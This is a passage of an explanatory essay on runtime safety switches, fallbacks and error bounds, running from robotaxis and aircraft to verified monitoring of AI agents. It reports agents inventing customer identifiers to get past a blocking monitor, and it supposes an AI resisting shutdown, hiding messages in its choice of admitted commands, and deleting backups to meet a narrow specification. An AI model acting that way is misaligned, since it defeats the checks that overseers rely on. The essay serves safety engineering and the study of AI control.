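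Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that vehicles there ask for confirmation less often. This shortens the queue but also removes a check that Waymo had added as a precaution. If all 7,000 crossings had been unassisted and comparable, we could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 2,300 goes wrong. Remote workers had approved some of them, so the evidence for crossing without help is weaker. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the engineer Missy Cummings calls instead for regulators to make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

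A fleet can also fall back before trouble starts, while roads are clear and operators are free. On 20 December, Waymo kept its service running for almost an hour after the surge began, partly because its protocol was to let passengers finish their trips, The Voice of San Francisco reports. In November 2026, the company reduced its fleet before a storm, then paused the service as streets flooded. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists two robotaxis that still got into trouble, one of which blocked a flooded intersection. The two events were too different to show how much acting earlier helped.

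### Chains of fallbacks

Engineers can chain several fallbacks so that the vehicle tries the least disruptive one first. In the design by Bansal and colleagues, the safety layer reports the missed obstacle to the planner and requests a new plan. If the new plan fails the check, the vehicle brakes to a stop. Similarly, a vehicle could try to reach the shoulder first, and stop in its lane only if that fails. It must still be able to brake safely throughout the first manoeuvre, so the chain does not reduce the clear distance it needs.

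Adding fallbacks helps less if they share a weakness. If each of three fallbacks fails once in 100 attempts, independently of the others, all three fail once in a million attempts. But if a fault that disables all three, such as a loss of power, occurs in one attempt in 1,000, they all fail about once in 1,000 attempts. Adding a fourth fallback that needs the same power supply would make almost no difference.

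During the San Francisco power cut, the last fallback was a person who came to move the vehicle. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 vehicles, and that first responders had to move two more. At a hearing in March 2026, city officials said that removing stalled robotaxis was not the city's responsibility, and Waymo agreed that first responders were doing too much of it.

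## Do many short checks add up to safety over a whole mission?

Even a reliable fallback protects the vehicle only if the switch activates it in time. At ten checks a second, an hour's drive includes 36,000 checks, and the switch could fail at any of them.

A short horizon limits how much prediction errors can grow within each check, however long the drive, but the chance that at least one check is wrong still grows with the number of checks. If each check has a one-in-a-million probability of wrongly letting the planner continue, then at ten checks a second the probabilities for an hour add up to 36,000 × 10⁻⁶, or 3.6 per cent. Checking a hundred times a second would raise the sum to 36 per cent, although more frequent checks ought to make the vehicle safer.

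*AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives a far stricter limit for commercial aviation of one in a billion per flight hour. If the error probabilities of 36,000 checks an hour are added up, each check can be wrong only once in 36 trillion times to meet that limit. Confirming that rate would take about 340,000 years of error-free driving.

### How much of the sum is real?

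The sum of the checks' risks is always a valid upper limit on the mission's risk, but it can be far too high. At ten checks a second, successive 4.1-second predictions overlap, so a brake failure at one moment lies within 41 of them and the sum counts it 41 times. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee for driving over the next n steps and avoids this repeated counting by adding the risks of consecutive blocks of that length. With 4.1-second blocks, a minute contains 15 blocks instead of 600 checks, though the total still grows linearly with time.

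Errors with a common cause also add up more slowly. Suppose the model leaves out ice, and one drive in a million is icy. Each check has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, but all the wrong checks fall on the same drives, so the risk per drive is still one in a million. This gives engineers little reassurance, because the FAA counts failures as a single failure unless they can be shown to be independent, and its guidance does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic.

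Sometimes the accumulation is unavoidable. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that overlook earlier safety instructions, but its central inequality applies to any system. If each new opportunity for harm carries a risk of at least ε after any safe history, the probability of harm within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, even if the opportunities are not independent. For ε of one in a million and n of 36,000, this gives 3.5 per cent, close to the 3.6 per cent from adding the risks. The inequality does not apply to the icy drive because a vehicle that has driven safely for ten minutes is probably not on ice, so its remaining risk is lower.

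If opportunities for harm continue for ever, harm is certain unless the risks shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. For example, if the risk were 3.6 per cent in the first hour and halved every hour, the total would never exceed 7.2 per cent. Ordinary wear and tear, however, increases the risk over time.

### Checks with no error rate of their own

With a sound model and a deterministic calculation, there is no chance of error in each check to add up over the mission. If the road always allows braking of at least 5 m/s² and the measurements stay within their stated limits, every check is correct, and the induction proof for the Simplex switch covers any number of checks. Such a check can still use random search. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) describes a filter that samples control sequences, and proves its safety at all later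 steps by induction.

The remaining risk is that an assumption fails. At 20 m/s, the vehicle covers 72 kilometres in an hour. If one kilometre of road in a million is more slippery than the model allows for, the chance of meeting one is about 0.007 per cent per hour, whether the switch checks ten times a second or a thousand. Longer missions still carry more risk because they expose the vehicle to more unusual conditions.

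This route requires disturbances with a known limit, and Gaussian gusts have none. For unbounded disturbances like these, *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) calculates in advance the probability of staying safe over a long period, then chooses each action so that this probability stays above a target. The check during operation is short because the long calculation is already done. However, that calculation needs a world model precise enough for the long horizon.

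A barrier function for a random system, also called a barrier certificate, gives another limit on the probability of harm over the whole run. If its value B starts at 0.001 and never rises on average, the probability of ever reaching harm is at most 0.001. But if B rises by an average of one millionth per step, the limit grows by 0.036 in an hour, the same 3.6 per cent as before.

A certificate learned from data may not fit the real system, so *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks during operation whether B rises on average. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and after each step multiplies it by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in B and λ is a number chosen before the step, small enough to keep the score from going negative. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. If B does not rise on average,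 neither does the score, so the chance of a false alarm at any point in a run is at most 5 per cent. If B rises by 0.01 at every step and λ is 10, the score grows by a tenth each time and the alarm comes after 32 steps, when B has risen by 0.32.

The 5 per cent limit applies to false alarms and does not cover missed ones. An alarm is evidence against the certificate and does not predict harm. In a test with a learned robot policy, Cao and colleagues connected the monitors to a predefined intervention, which reduced the number of unsafe runs and added 0.43 milliseconds per step.

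### A planner that keeps asking

Errors also accumulate within a single check if the planner can try again after a rejection. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) study when a safety guarantee holds for every possible planner in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. They begin with a common design whose guarantee does not hold for every planner.

Suppose a planner proposes ten ways around an obstacle, all of them unsafe. The switch checks each one using a separate noisy measurement and admits 5 per cent of unsafe proposals. The chance that it rejects all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one gets through is 40 per cent. With fifty unsafe proposals, that chance rises to 92 per cent. This can happen without any harmful intent, because many planners routinely generate several candidates and retry after a rejection.

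These figures assume independent errors. With ten proposals, the risk can range from 5 per cent, if the errors always coincide, to 50 per cent, if they never do. Over the hour's drive, ten proposals per check could raise the summed risk from 3.6 to 36 per cent.

The remedy is to certify a whole set of actions before the planner chooses one. Wan and colleagues call an action viable if it keeps the system safe and leaves the fallback able to take over afterwards. They proved that, for the worst possible planner, the probability of carrying out a non-viable proposal equals the probability that the admitted set contains any non-viable action. A non-viable action can get through only if it is in the set, and a planner that knows the true state will pick it whenever it is there. The error limit must therefore apply to the whole set rather than to each proposal separately.

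One calculation can certify such a set for the vehicle. At 20 m/s with 4 metres of slack, the vehicle can accelerate at up to 2.4 m/s² for the next tenth of a second and still keep its one-metre margin. The switch admits every command from full braking up to that limit. The planner can submit fifty commands without raising the risk, because all fifty checks depend on the same measurement of the slack.

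### A bound for the mission

Over T checks, Wan and colleagues prove that

P(harm) ≤ ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η.

Here ᾱ_t is an upper bound on the probability that the set admitted at check t contains a non-viable action, and η is the probability that something proved at design time, such as the fallback's ability to recover, turns out to be false. The mission bound holds for every planner, even one that tries to cause harm, and it stays the same if engineers replace the planner during the mission. A poor planner only makes the fallback act more often.

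This is still a sum over checks, but part of it can be replaced by a single term. At each check, software computes a range of states that should contain the true one, and the switch admits only actions that are viable for every state in the range. If the measured slack may be wrong by half a metre, for example, the vehicle may accelerate at only 1.2 m/s² instead of 2.4. The bound then becomes

P(harm) ≤ Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η,

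where Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside its range during the mission, and ε_t is the probability that the switch makes a mistake in applying its own rule. A correct deterministic calculation makes every ε_t zero and leaves Γ + η. In the original Simplex design, which assumes that the state is known exactly, only η remains.

Keeping Γ fixed on a longer mission requires wider ranges, but under favourable conditions they need to be only slightly wider. Suppose the distance measurement has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the engineers divide a Γ of 0.001 equally among the checks. The range must then extend 48 centimetres to either side for a one-minute drive, 56 for an hour and 59 for ten hours. These figures depend on the far tails of the Gaussian distribution, though, and an unnoticed sensor offset of half a metre would invalidate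 the calculation even for the shortest drive.

The ranges must also contain all the state variables at once. If software gives each of 13 variables a range that is right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all 13 are right only 51 per cent of the time. The ranges must also hold for any planner, so calibrating them on one planner's ordinary driving is not enough for a planner that replaces it.

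### Situations that look alike

No switch can act on a difference that its sensors do not show. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, 69 metres from the wall. On a dry road it may carry on for now, but on a wet road that allows only 3 m/s² it must brake immediately. Wan and colleagues prove that in such a case

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

Here ᾱ is the largest acceptable probability of allowing an unsafe action on the wet road, and β is the probability of refusing to let the vehicle continue on the dry road. δ is the total variation distance between the distributions of sensor readings on the two roads.

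If the reports would be the same on wet and dry roads, δ is zero, and a switch that makes the dangerous mistake on at most 1 per cent of wet roads must refuse on at least 99 per cent of dry ones. If δ is 0.9, it must still refuse on at least 9 per cent of dry ones. This is because the switch lets the vehicle carry on with probability at most ᾱ on the wet road, and changing the road can alter that probability by at most δ. The probability on the dry road is therefore at most ᾱ + δ. It must also be at least 1 − β, so β must be at least 1 − ᾱ − δ.

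A better algorithm cannot overcome this limit, but a brief test of the brakes could, because it would raise δ. Without such a test, the engineers can show in advance that the road is never that slippery, allow only actions that are safe on both roads, or let the fallback take over. Partial observation therefore makes the vehicle more cautious but does not necessarily make it less safe.

### No way around the switch

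The most important assumption behind these theorems is that every command from the planner passes through the switch. If the planner has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the actuators directly, the guarantee does not cover what it does in those cases. A rule that skips the check when the planner reports high confidence is also a bypass, even without a physical connection, because it lets the planner control its own supervision. Letting the planner narrow the list of certified actions is harmless, because it can only remove options.

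Wan and colleagues also assume a single switch, and say that their accounting would need to be redone for several switches on separate channels. They take the set of viable actions and the proof of the fallback as given, and report no experiments. Their contribution is to show which part of the system must be proven safe. If the engineers define viability badly, the theorem still holds but guarantees the wrong thing. For example, their definition could easily leave out a harm that develops slowly.

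### Harms slower than the horizon

On 3 October 2025, a Boeing 737 flying from Pisa to Glasgow Prestwick in Storm Amy landed at Manchester with only 363 kilograms of fuel. UK Aviation News' *Boeing 737 lands at Manchester with just 363kg of fuel* (2026) reports that none of the 177 people on board was injured. LBC's *Ryanair plane narrowly escaped disaster after landing with just three minutes left* reports that the crew had loaded two extra tonnes of fuel because of the forecast. They abandoned two landings at Prestwick after warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Manchester then refused to take them, apparently because of a breakdown in communication at the airport, and they abandoned a third landing, at Edinburgh, after another windshear warning.

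Each time, the crew's fallback worked and the aircraft climbed away safely. A check of terrain, speed and height over the next few minutes could have approved every attempt. But each attempt burned fuel, leaving the aircraft fewer chances to land.

Centrum.cz's *Letadlu Ryanairu po třech nezdařených přistáních téměř došlo palivo* gives the fuel figures from the accident investigators' report. The aircraft had 2,100 kilograms left after its third failed landing attempt and landed in Manchester with 363, so it burned 1,737 kilograms on the way. The required final reserve, enough for 30 minutes of flight, was 1,101 kilograms. To land with that reserve, the aircraft would have needed 2,838 kilograms when it left Edinburgh, 738 more than it had. Newcastle was closer, but the crew did not consider it.

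A short check can prevent this if the state includes fuel, as in the spacecraft example from Hobbs and colleagues. Before each landing attempt, the check determines whether the aircraft could abandon the attempt and still reach another available airport with its reserve intact. For Edinburgh, with Manchester as the alternative, the threshold would have been 2,838 kilograms plus the fuel for the failed attempt. The induction proof then works as it does for braking distance, with fuel as a second kind of slack.

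The check covers a short period, but it relies on a fuel prediction that covers a longer one. The crew expected to reach Manchester with 500 to 700 kilograms of fuel, while the onboard computer predicted 300. Relative to the fuel burned on the way, the crew's estimate was off by 8 to 19 per cent and the computer's by 4. Such errors accumulate but do not compound. At the reserve's burn rate of 37 kilograms a minute, a 10 per cent error would take five hours to add up to the whole reserve.

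Whether another airport will be available is harder to predict. The AAIB, the UK's air accident investigator, describes a Boeing 787 that was waiting to land at Manchester in high winds in December 2023. Its planned alternative, East Midlands, refused it for lack of capacity. The aircraft diverted to Birmingham, abandoned a landing there because of windshear, and finally landed with less than its final reserve fuel. One storm can close or fill several airports at once, so a recoverable region is too large if it is calculated as though each airport's availability were independent of the others.

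### Safe commands that ruin the mission

A vehicle can also avoid every collision and still make its task impossible. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a vehicle that had to pass checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal on limited fuel. They inserted faults into the planner's commands, such as skipping a checkpoint or taking a route that used too much fuel. Their monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if it would make the driving unsafe or the mission infeasible. The fallback keeps the vehicle in its lane and slows it down.

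They ran each method 108 times.

| What the monitor checks | Missions completed | Infeasible missions detected | Restricted area entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Driving safety only (Simplex) | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Driving safety and mission, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The Simplex monitor had a zero detection rate because its specification left out the checkpoints, restricted areas and budget, not because the architecture was flawed. The monitor that checked the mission rules but did not look ahead detected many faults, usually too late for the mission to be completed.

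With a horizon of one step, the full monitor completed 52 per cent of missions and used the fallback about 17 times per run. With four steps, it completed 72 per cent and used the fallback about five times. Extending the horizon to eight steps brought almost no further gain.

The fallback was the weaker part. Tsai and Hariri examined 30 failed runs and found that the fallback had activated in all of them. In 24, the vehicle failed the basic driving-safety requirements, so this fallback did not provide the guarantee that a Simplex proof needs. Late or missing detection contributed to only nine of the failures. They recommend a stronger recovery controller that can also replan the mission.

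## Can these methods cover plans made by general-purpose AI?

Engineers know roughly what a better fallback would do for a vehicle like Tsai and Hariri's. It would slow the car safely and find another route. A language model agent is harder to supervise because it chooses its own actions through software tools, and may run a company's servers one hour and order supplies the next. Before engineers can use a switch to supervise it, someone has to work out which states are recoverable and how recovery would work.

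### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI use a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to show that the system is safe. Developers need not understand how the AI works, because the proof concerns the effects of its output in the modelled world. The paper's examples range from translating computer code to stabilising the climate.

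They also suggest limiting how long a verified system runs. When the time is up, the developers verify it again, and if verification fails, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode. While the system runs, a monitor checks for signs that the world model is wrong. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so such a system also needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. In their self-driving example, the backup has a smaller specification to meet, and its world model relies on fewer assumptions about the surroundings.

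Shorter deployments can reduce the total risk because developers can take new measurements, correct the world model or switch to the backup between them. The shorter length alone does not reduce it, since under the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound that Dalrymple and colleagues use, 100 deployments of 100 steps each get the same guarantee as one of 10,000 steps.

Dalrymple had proposed a similar time limit in 2023, mainly to keep people in control. A capable AI might resist a shutdown button, so Dalrymple suggested a shutdown timer instead. The AI's score would depend only on events before the timer ran out, so the AI would gain nothing by preventing the shutdown or by acquiring power to use afterward.

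A timer alone has the same weakness as a shield with a short look-ahead. An agent that has to prevent server outages until midnight could delete all the backup copies at 11 pm to save money and still meet its specification. Dalrymple wanted the AI to care about shutting itself down gracefully, but a verifier needs a more exact condition, namely that the system is recoverable when the time runs out.

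### From backup policies to proof tools

The idea then became part of a research programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), set out a plan to train special-purpose policies with safety guarantees over a finite horizon. A backup policy would take over whenever verification of the main policy failed. The backup would perform the task less well but have stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. Dalrymple wanted the first applications to be scientifically well understood and not too sensitive to starting conditions, which excludes systems where small errors grow exponentially. Balancing an electricity grid was one candidate.

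ARIA later cancelled the part of the programme that was to train these policies. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities a dedicated team would have developed seemed likely to arrive anyway.

Nora Ammann, who has since become the programme's director, writes in the May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning to tools that help AI agents and people write and check proofs. She adds that the programme changed direction partly because the international consensus it had hoped for, that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers", had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann still lists a main controller with a runtime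 monitor and a backup controller among the systems the programme might certify, but now as one application among many.

### The case for short checks

Ammann defended short horizons in a 2025 reply to critics of guaranteed safe AI. She conceded that it is an open question how far ahead anyone can verify that a policy is safe or recoverable. But she argued that the approach would still be useful if only short horizons were practical, and gave Black-Box Simplex as an example. In her account, the verifier only has to show that the advanced controller keeps the system in states from which the fallback could recover it, which means looking at least two steps ahead.

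A check that short is enough in the original Simplex design, but a black-box switch must predict the fallback's whole manoeuvre every time. Ammann's argument therefore works best where the fallback is quick. Suppose an AI cools the planet by having aircraft spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If the spraying stopped suddenly, the suppressed warming would return quickly, so a safe fallback might have to phase out the spraying over decades. Each check would then need a prediction covering those decades.

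Ammann also considers recoverability easier to verify than safety. This is true of the calculation at each check, but the specification still has to list the harms to avoid. If it leaves one out, states that lead to that harm will count as recoverable.

A very capable AI might also hide a message in an answer that looks harmless. Ammann suggests proving that an answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can convey at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer. A Simplex switch cannot offer this protection because the planner can choose any command the switch admits. If the switch admits 1,024 commands, each choice can carry 10 bits. At ten checks a second, an hour of driving could carry 45 kilobytes, enough for several thousand words.

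### The critics

Ammann was responding in part to Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but thinks that some of its advocates promise too much. He argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the real world. He thinks the time would be better spent working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered a similar objection by arguing that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This helps runtime assurance, because a monitor can test some of the explicit assumptions while the system runs. But it does not show that anyone can build a good enough model.

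Hatfield-Dodds has also called runtime monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But the guarantee depends on a model, and the monitor is there to test that model.

Ammann's main reply is that the world model has to be sound but need not be exact. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can build sound models that are also precise enough to be useful. This doubt is hard to dismiss where people are involved. A model in which the recipient of an email may respond in any way is sound, but it rules out every plan that depends on the response, just as the vaguest brake model ruled out every plan that relied on the brakes. Ammann agrees that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. She recommends it for areas like electricity grids and supply chains.

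Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that guarantees about physical systems can at best cover rough approximations of their behaviour over short periods. This is a serious objection to certifying a whole plan in advance, but it matters less for a Simplex switch, which can work with a rough model over a short period as long as the model is sound. Dickson's stronger objection is that the most worrying AI threats are too complicated to model at all.

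For machines that make DNA to order, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying that the risk from each requested sequence stays below a fixed limit. Dickson replies that the only precise way to predict a new virus's effects would be to simulate a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann answers that a much cruder check could be sound. It would reject any virus whose proteins might help it enter a human cell, and would also block some useful gene therapies.

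That check covers only one route to harm. Dickson had already mentioned another, in which someone inserts a sequence directly into a cell's DNA. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, favours a list of permitted sequences. A biosafety board could make the difficult judgement of which sequences to permit, and the machine would only have to compare each order with the list, without predicting anything.

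Dalrymple and colleagues offer another reply to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if an AI can do this, it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models. But feedback weakens this inference. A driver can cross a country by constantly correcting the steering, without being able to predict the wheel's position an hour ahead. An AI could succeed in the same way, even if a verifier lacked a model accurate enough to certify the whole plan in advance. The argument is more convincing for short checks, because the switch also gets new measurements.

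Some advocates of verification would avoid agents and use AI only as a tool that answers questions. Hatfield-Dodds points out that anyone can turn such a tool into an agent with a simple loop that queries the tool for the next action and carries it out. A switch could supervise that loop like any other controller, but only if whoever writes the loop includes the switch.

### Who supplies the recoverable region?

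A short formula gives the recoverable region for the braking vehicle, but nobody has such a formula for everything an agent can do with a company's email, bank account and servers.

An untrusted AI could help find a recoverable region. Ammann's 2026 thesis describes certificates that are hard to find but easy to check, such as Lyapunov functions. The AI could propose a region with a certificate for it, and a small trusted program would check the certificate. If the certificate is wrong, the check fails and the region is not used.

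The program still needs a world model and a specification to check the certificate against. If an AI writes those too and leaves out a possible harm, the proof may succeed anyway. Ammann therefore wants people to write the models with AI assistance and to be able to audit them.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports how often the language model GPT-4o got such translations wrong. When it translated planning problems from ordinary English into a formal language, the results were grammatically valid in 96.1 per cent of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8 per cent. A specification can therefore pass a grammar check and still mean the wrong thing. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the models of late 2026 make such mistakes.

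Ammann proposes covering the breadth of general-purpose AI by building many narrow systems with the same tools, each with its own world model. This is sensible for separate tasks, but a general-purpose agent may combine several domains in one plan. Suppose an agent cancels a storage subscription to save money. The finance model treats this as recoverable, because the company can subscribe again tomorrow. The server model assumes that the backup copies in that storage will always be available. If the storage provider deletes them on cancellation, the servers are no longer in a recoverable state, although neither model has recorded a problem. A switch could detect this only if models from different domains fit together, which ARIA's programme is trying to achieve.

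### Verified agents in practice

According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified agent systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies they reviewed demonstrated exhaustive checking for realistic software tasks, which may take hundreds of actions. Agents already work on a much larger scale. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program, work estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

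The 30-action limit would have little effect on a Simplex switch, which does not have to certify the whole plan. Runtime monitors for agents check actions as they come, but their guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. The table describes five of the systems in the review.

| System | What it checks | What its guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| AgentProof | A workflow laid out in advance as a graph | Every run of that graph, for the rules checked |
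| VeriGuard | Actions, using a policy verified beforehand | The properties proved for that policy |
| Agent-C | The order of tool calls, as the model writes them | Compliance with the formal rules supplied |
| AgentSpec | Each action, using rules that people write | Enforcement of those rules, one step at a time |
| ProbGuard | The chance of a coming violation, using a model learned from past runs | A statistical limit on the error of its warnings |

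AgentProof can check graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but it cannot verify a plan the agent makes up as it goes along. The guarantees of the first four systems also apply to rules about the agent's actions, which may not capture all the consequences. For example, an agent can refund the wrong person even if it looks up a customer's record, gets the required approval and issues the refund in the correct order.

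Most of these systems also lack a proper fallback. Dantas and colleagues found none that builds a safe alternative sequence of actions after detecting a violation. Agent-C can replace a single action, while the others block the action or abandon the task. Blocking is safe only if the system can safely remain in its current state. For example, if an agent has withdrawn money from one account and the monitor blocks the deposit into another, the money is left in neither account.

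One study in the review tested a monitor that blocks agents' actions in simulated customer-service tasks. The monitor stopped up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents made up customer identifiers to get past the identity check. Such retries also give the monitor more chances to make a mistake. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as very low because it rests on one study in a narrow domain. The study also used two small models, so stronger ones might behave differently.

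Agent-C's results suggest that replacing an action can work better than blocking it. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance with the rules rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and its task success from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. Newer studies that Dantas and colleagues found after their main search also had mixed results. In one benchmark, the best agent completed fewer than 40 per cent of tasks while obeying all the safety rules. In another, an agent designed for safety did much better than ordinary agents.

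These methods are further along for physical machines, because engineers can calculate where a car or robot could go. For example, SanDRA's check on a language model's driving decisions carries a formal guarantee under its traffic assumptions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* sets out a research agenda for Simplex designs with foundation models. The agenda itself provides no guarantee, and each system built from it would need its own verified switch and recoverable region.

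### Undoing what an agent has done

Engineers can save a copy of software's state and restore it later, which they can't do with a car. For changes to a company's computers, the saved copy can serve as the safe state and restoring it as the fallback.

Suppose an agent is moving a customer database to new servers, and the specification allows at most 30 minutes of downtime. Restoring the old database takes 20 minutes. After the agent takes the database offline, the switch checks once a minute and lets the agent continue only if another minute of work and a full restore would still fit into the 30 minutes. If the agent has not finished after 10 minutes, the switch starts the restore, whether the agent's plan has 20 actions or 2,000.

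This gate in front of the agent's changes has a formal guarantee only if its assumptions hold. The restore must never take more than 20 minutes, so the company has to test it regularly and allow for growth in the database. The saved copy must also be intact, so the agent must not have permission to change or delete it. A gate that uses a second language model to review each change has no such guarantee. Dantas and colleagues report that reviewers of this kind have caught at most 90 per cent of the errors in agents' plans.

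Restoring the database does not undo emails the agent has sent since the copy was made. It can also lose orders. If the database stayed online and took 50 orders a minute, going back to a two-hour-old copy would lose 6,000 orders unless the company had recorded them elsewhere.

Some actions cannot be reversed, but a later action can make up for them. For example, the company can refund a mistaken charge. Database engineers call the later action a compensating transaction. The customer is still without the money until the refund arrives, so the specification has to include a limit on the delay.

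If an agent publishes someone's medical records, the system cannot return to a safe state. A switch that relies on recovery therefore cannot make such an action safe, and the check has to rule out the harm before the agent acts. If the harm might appear only months later, the check again has to predict that far ahead. One solution is a rule about the action itself, such as a ban on sending any file from the medical database. Software can check this immediately without predicting what the recipient will do, but the rule may miss harmful messages that contain no such file.

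Another solution is to delay the action. If the company holds every outgoing payment for an hour, it can cancel a mistaken one, but only if someone or something detects the mistake within that hour. The delay also slows the agent down, and some payments cannot wait.

The company can also require a person to approve irreversible actions. AgentProof examined 18 agent workflows and found that 55 per cent failed a rule about human approval. If 1,000 agents each request approval ten times an hour and each review takes one minute, the company needs at least 167 people reviewing at any time. It needs fewer if it makes more of the agents' actions reversible.
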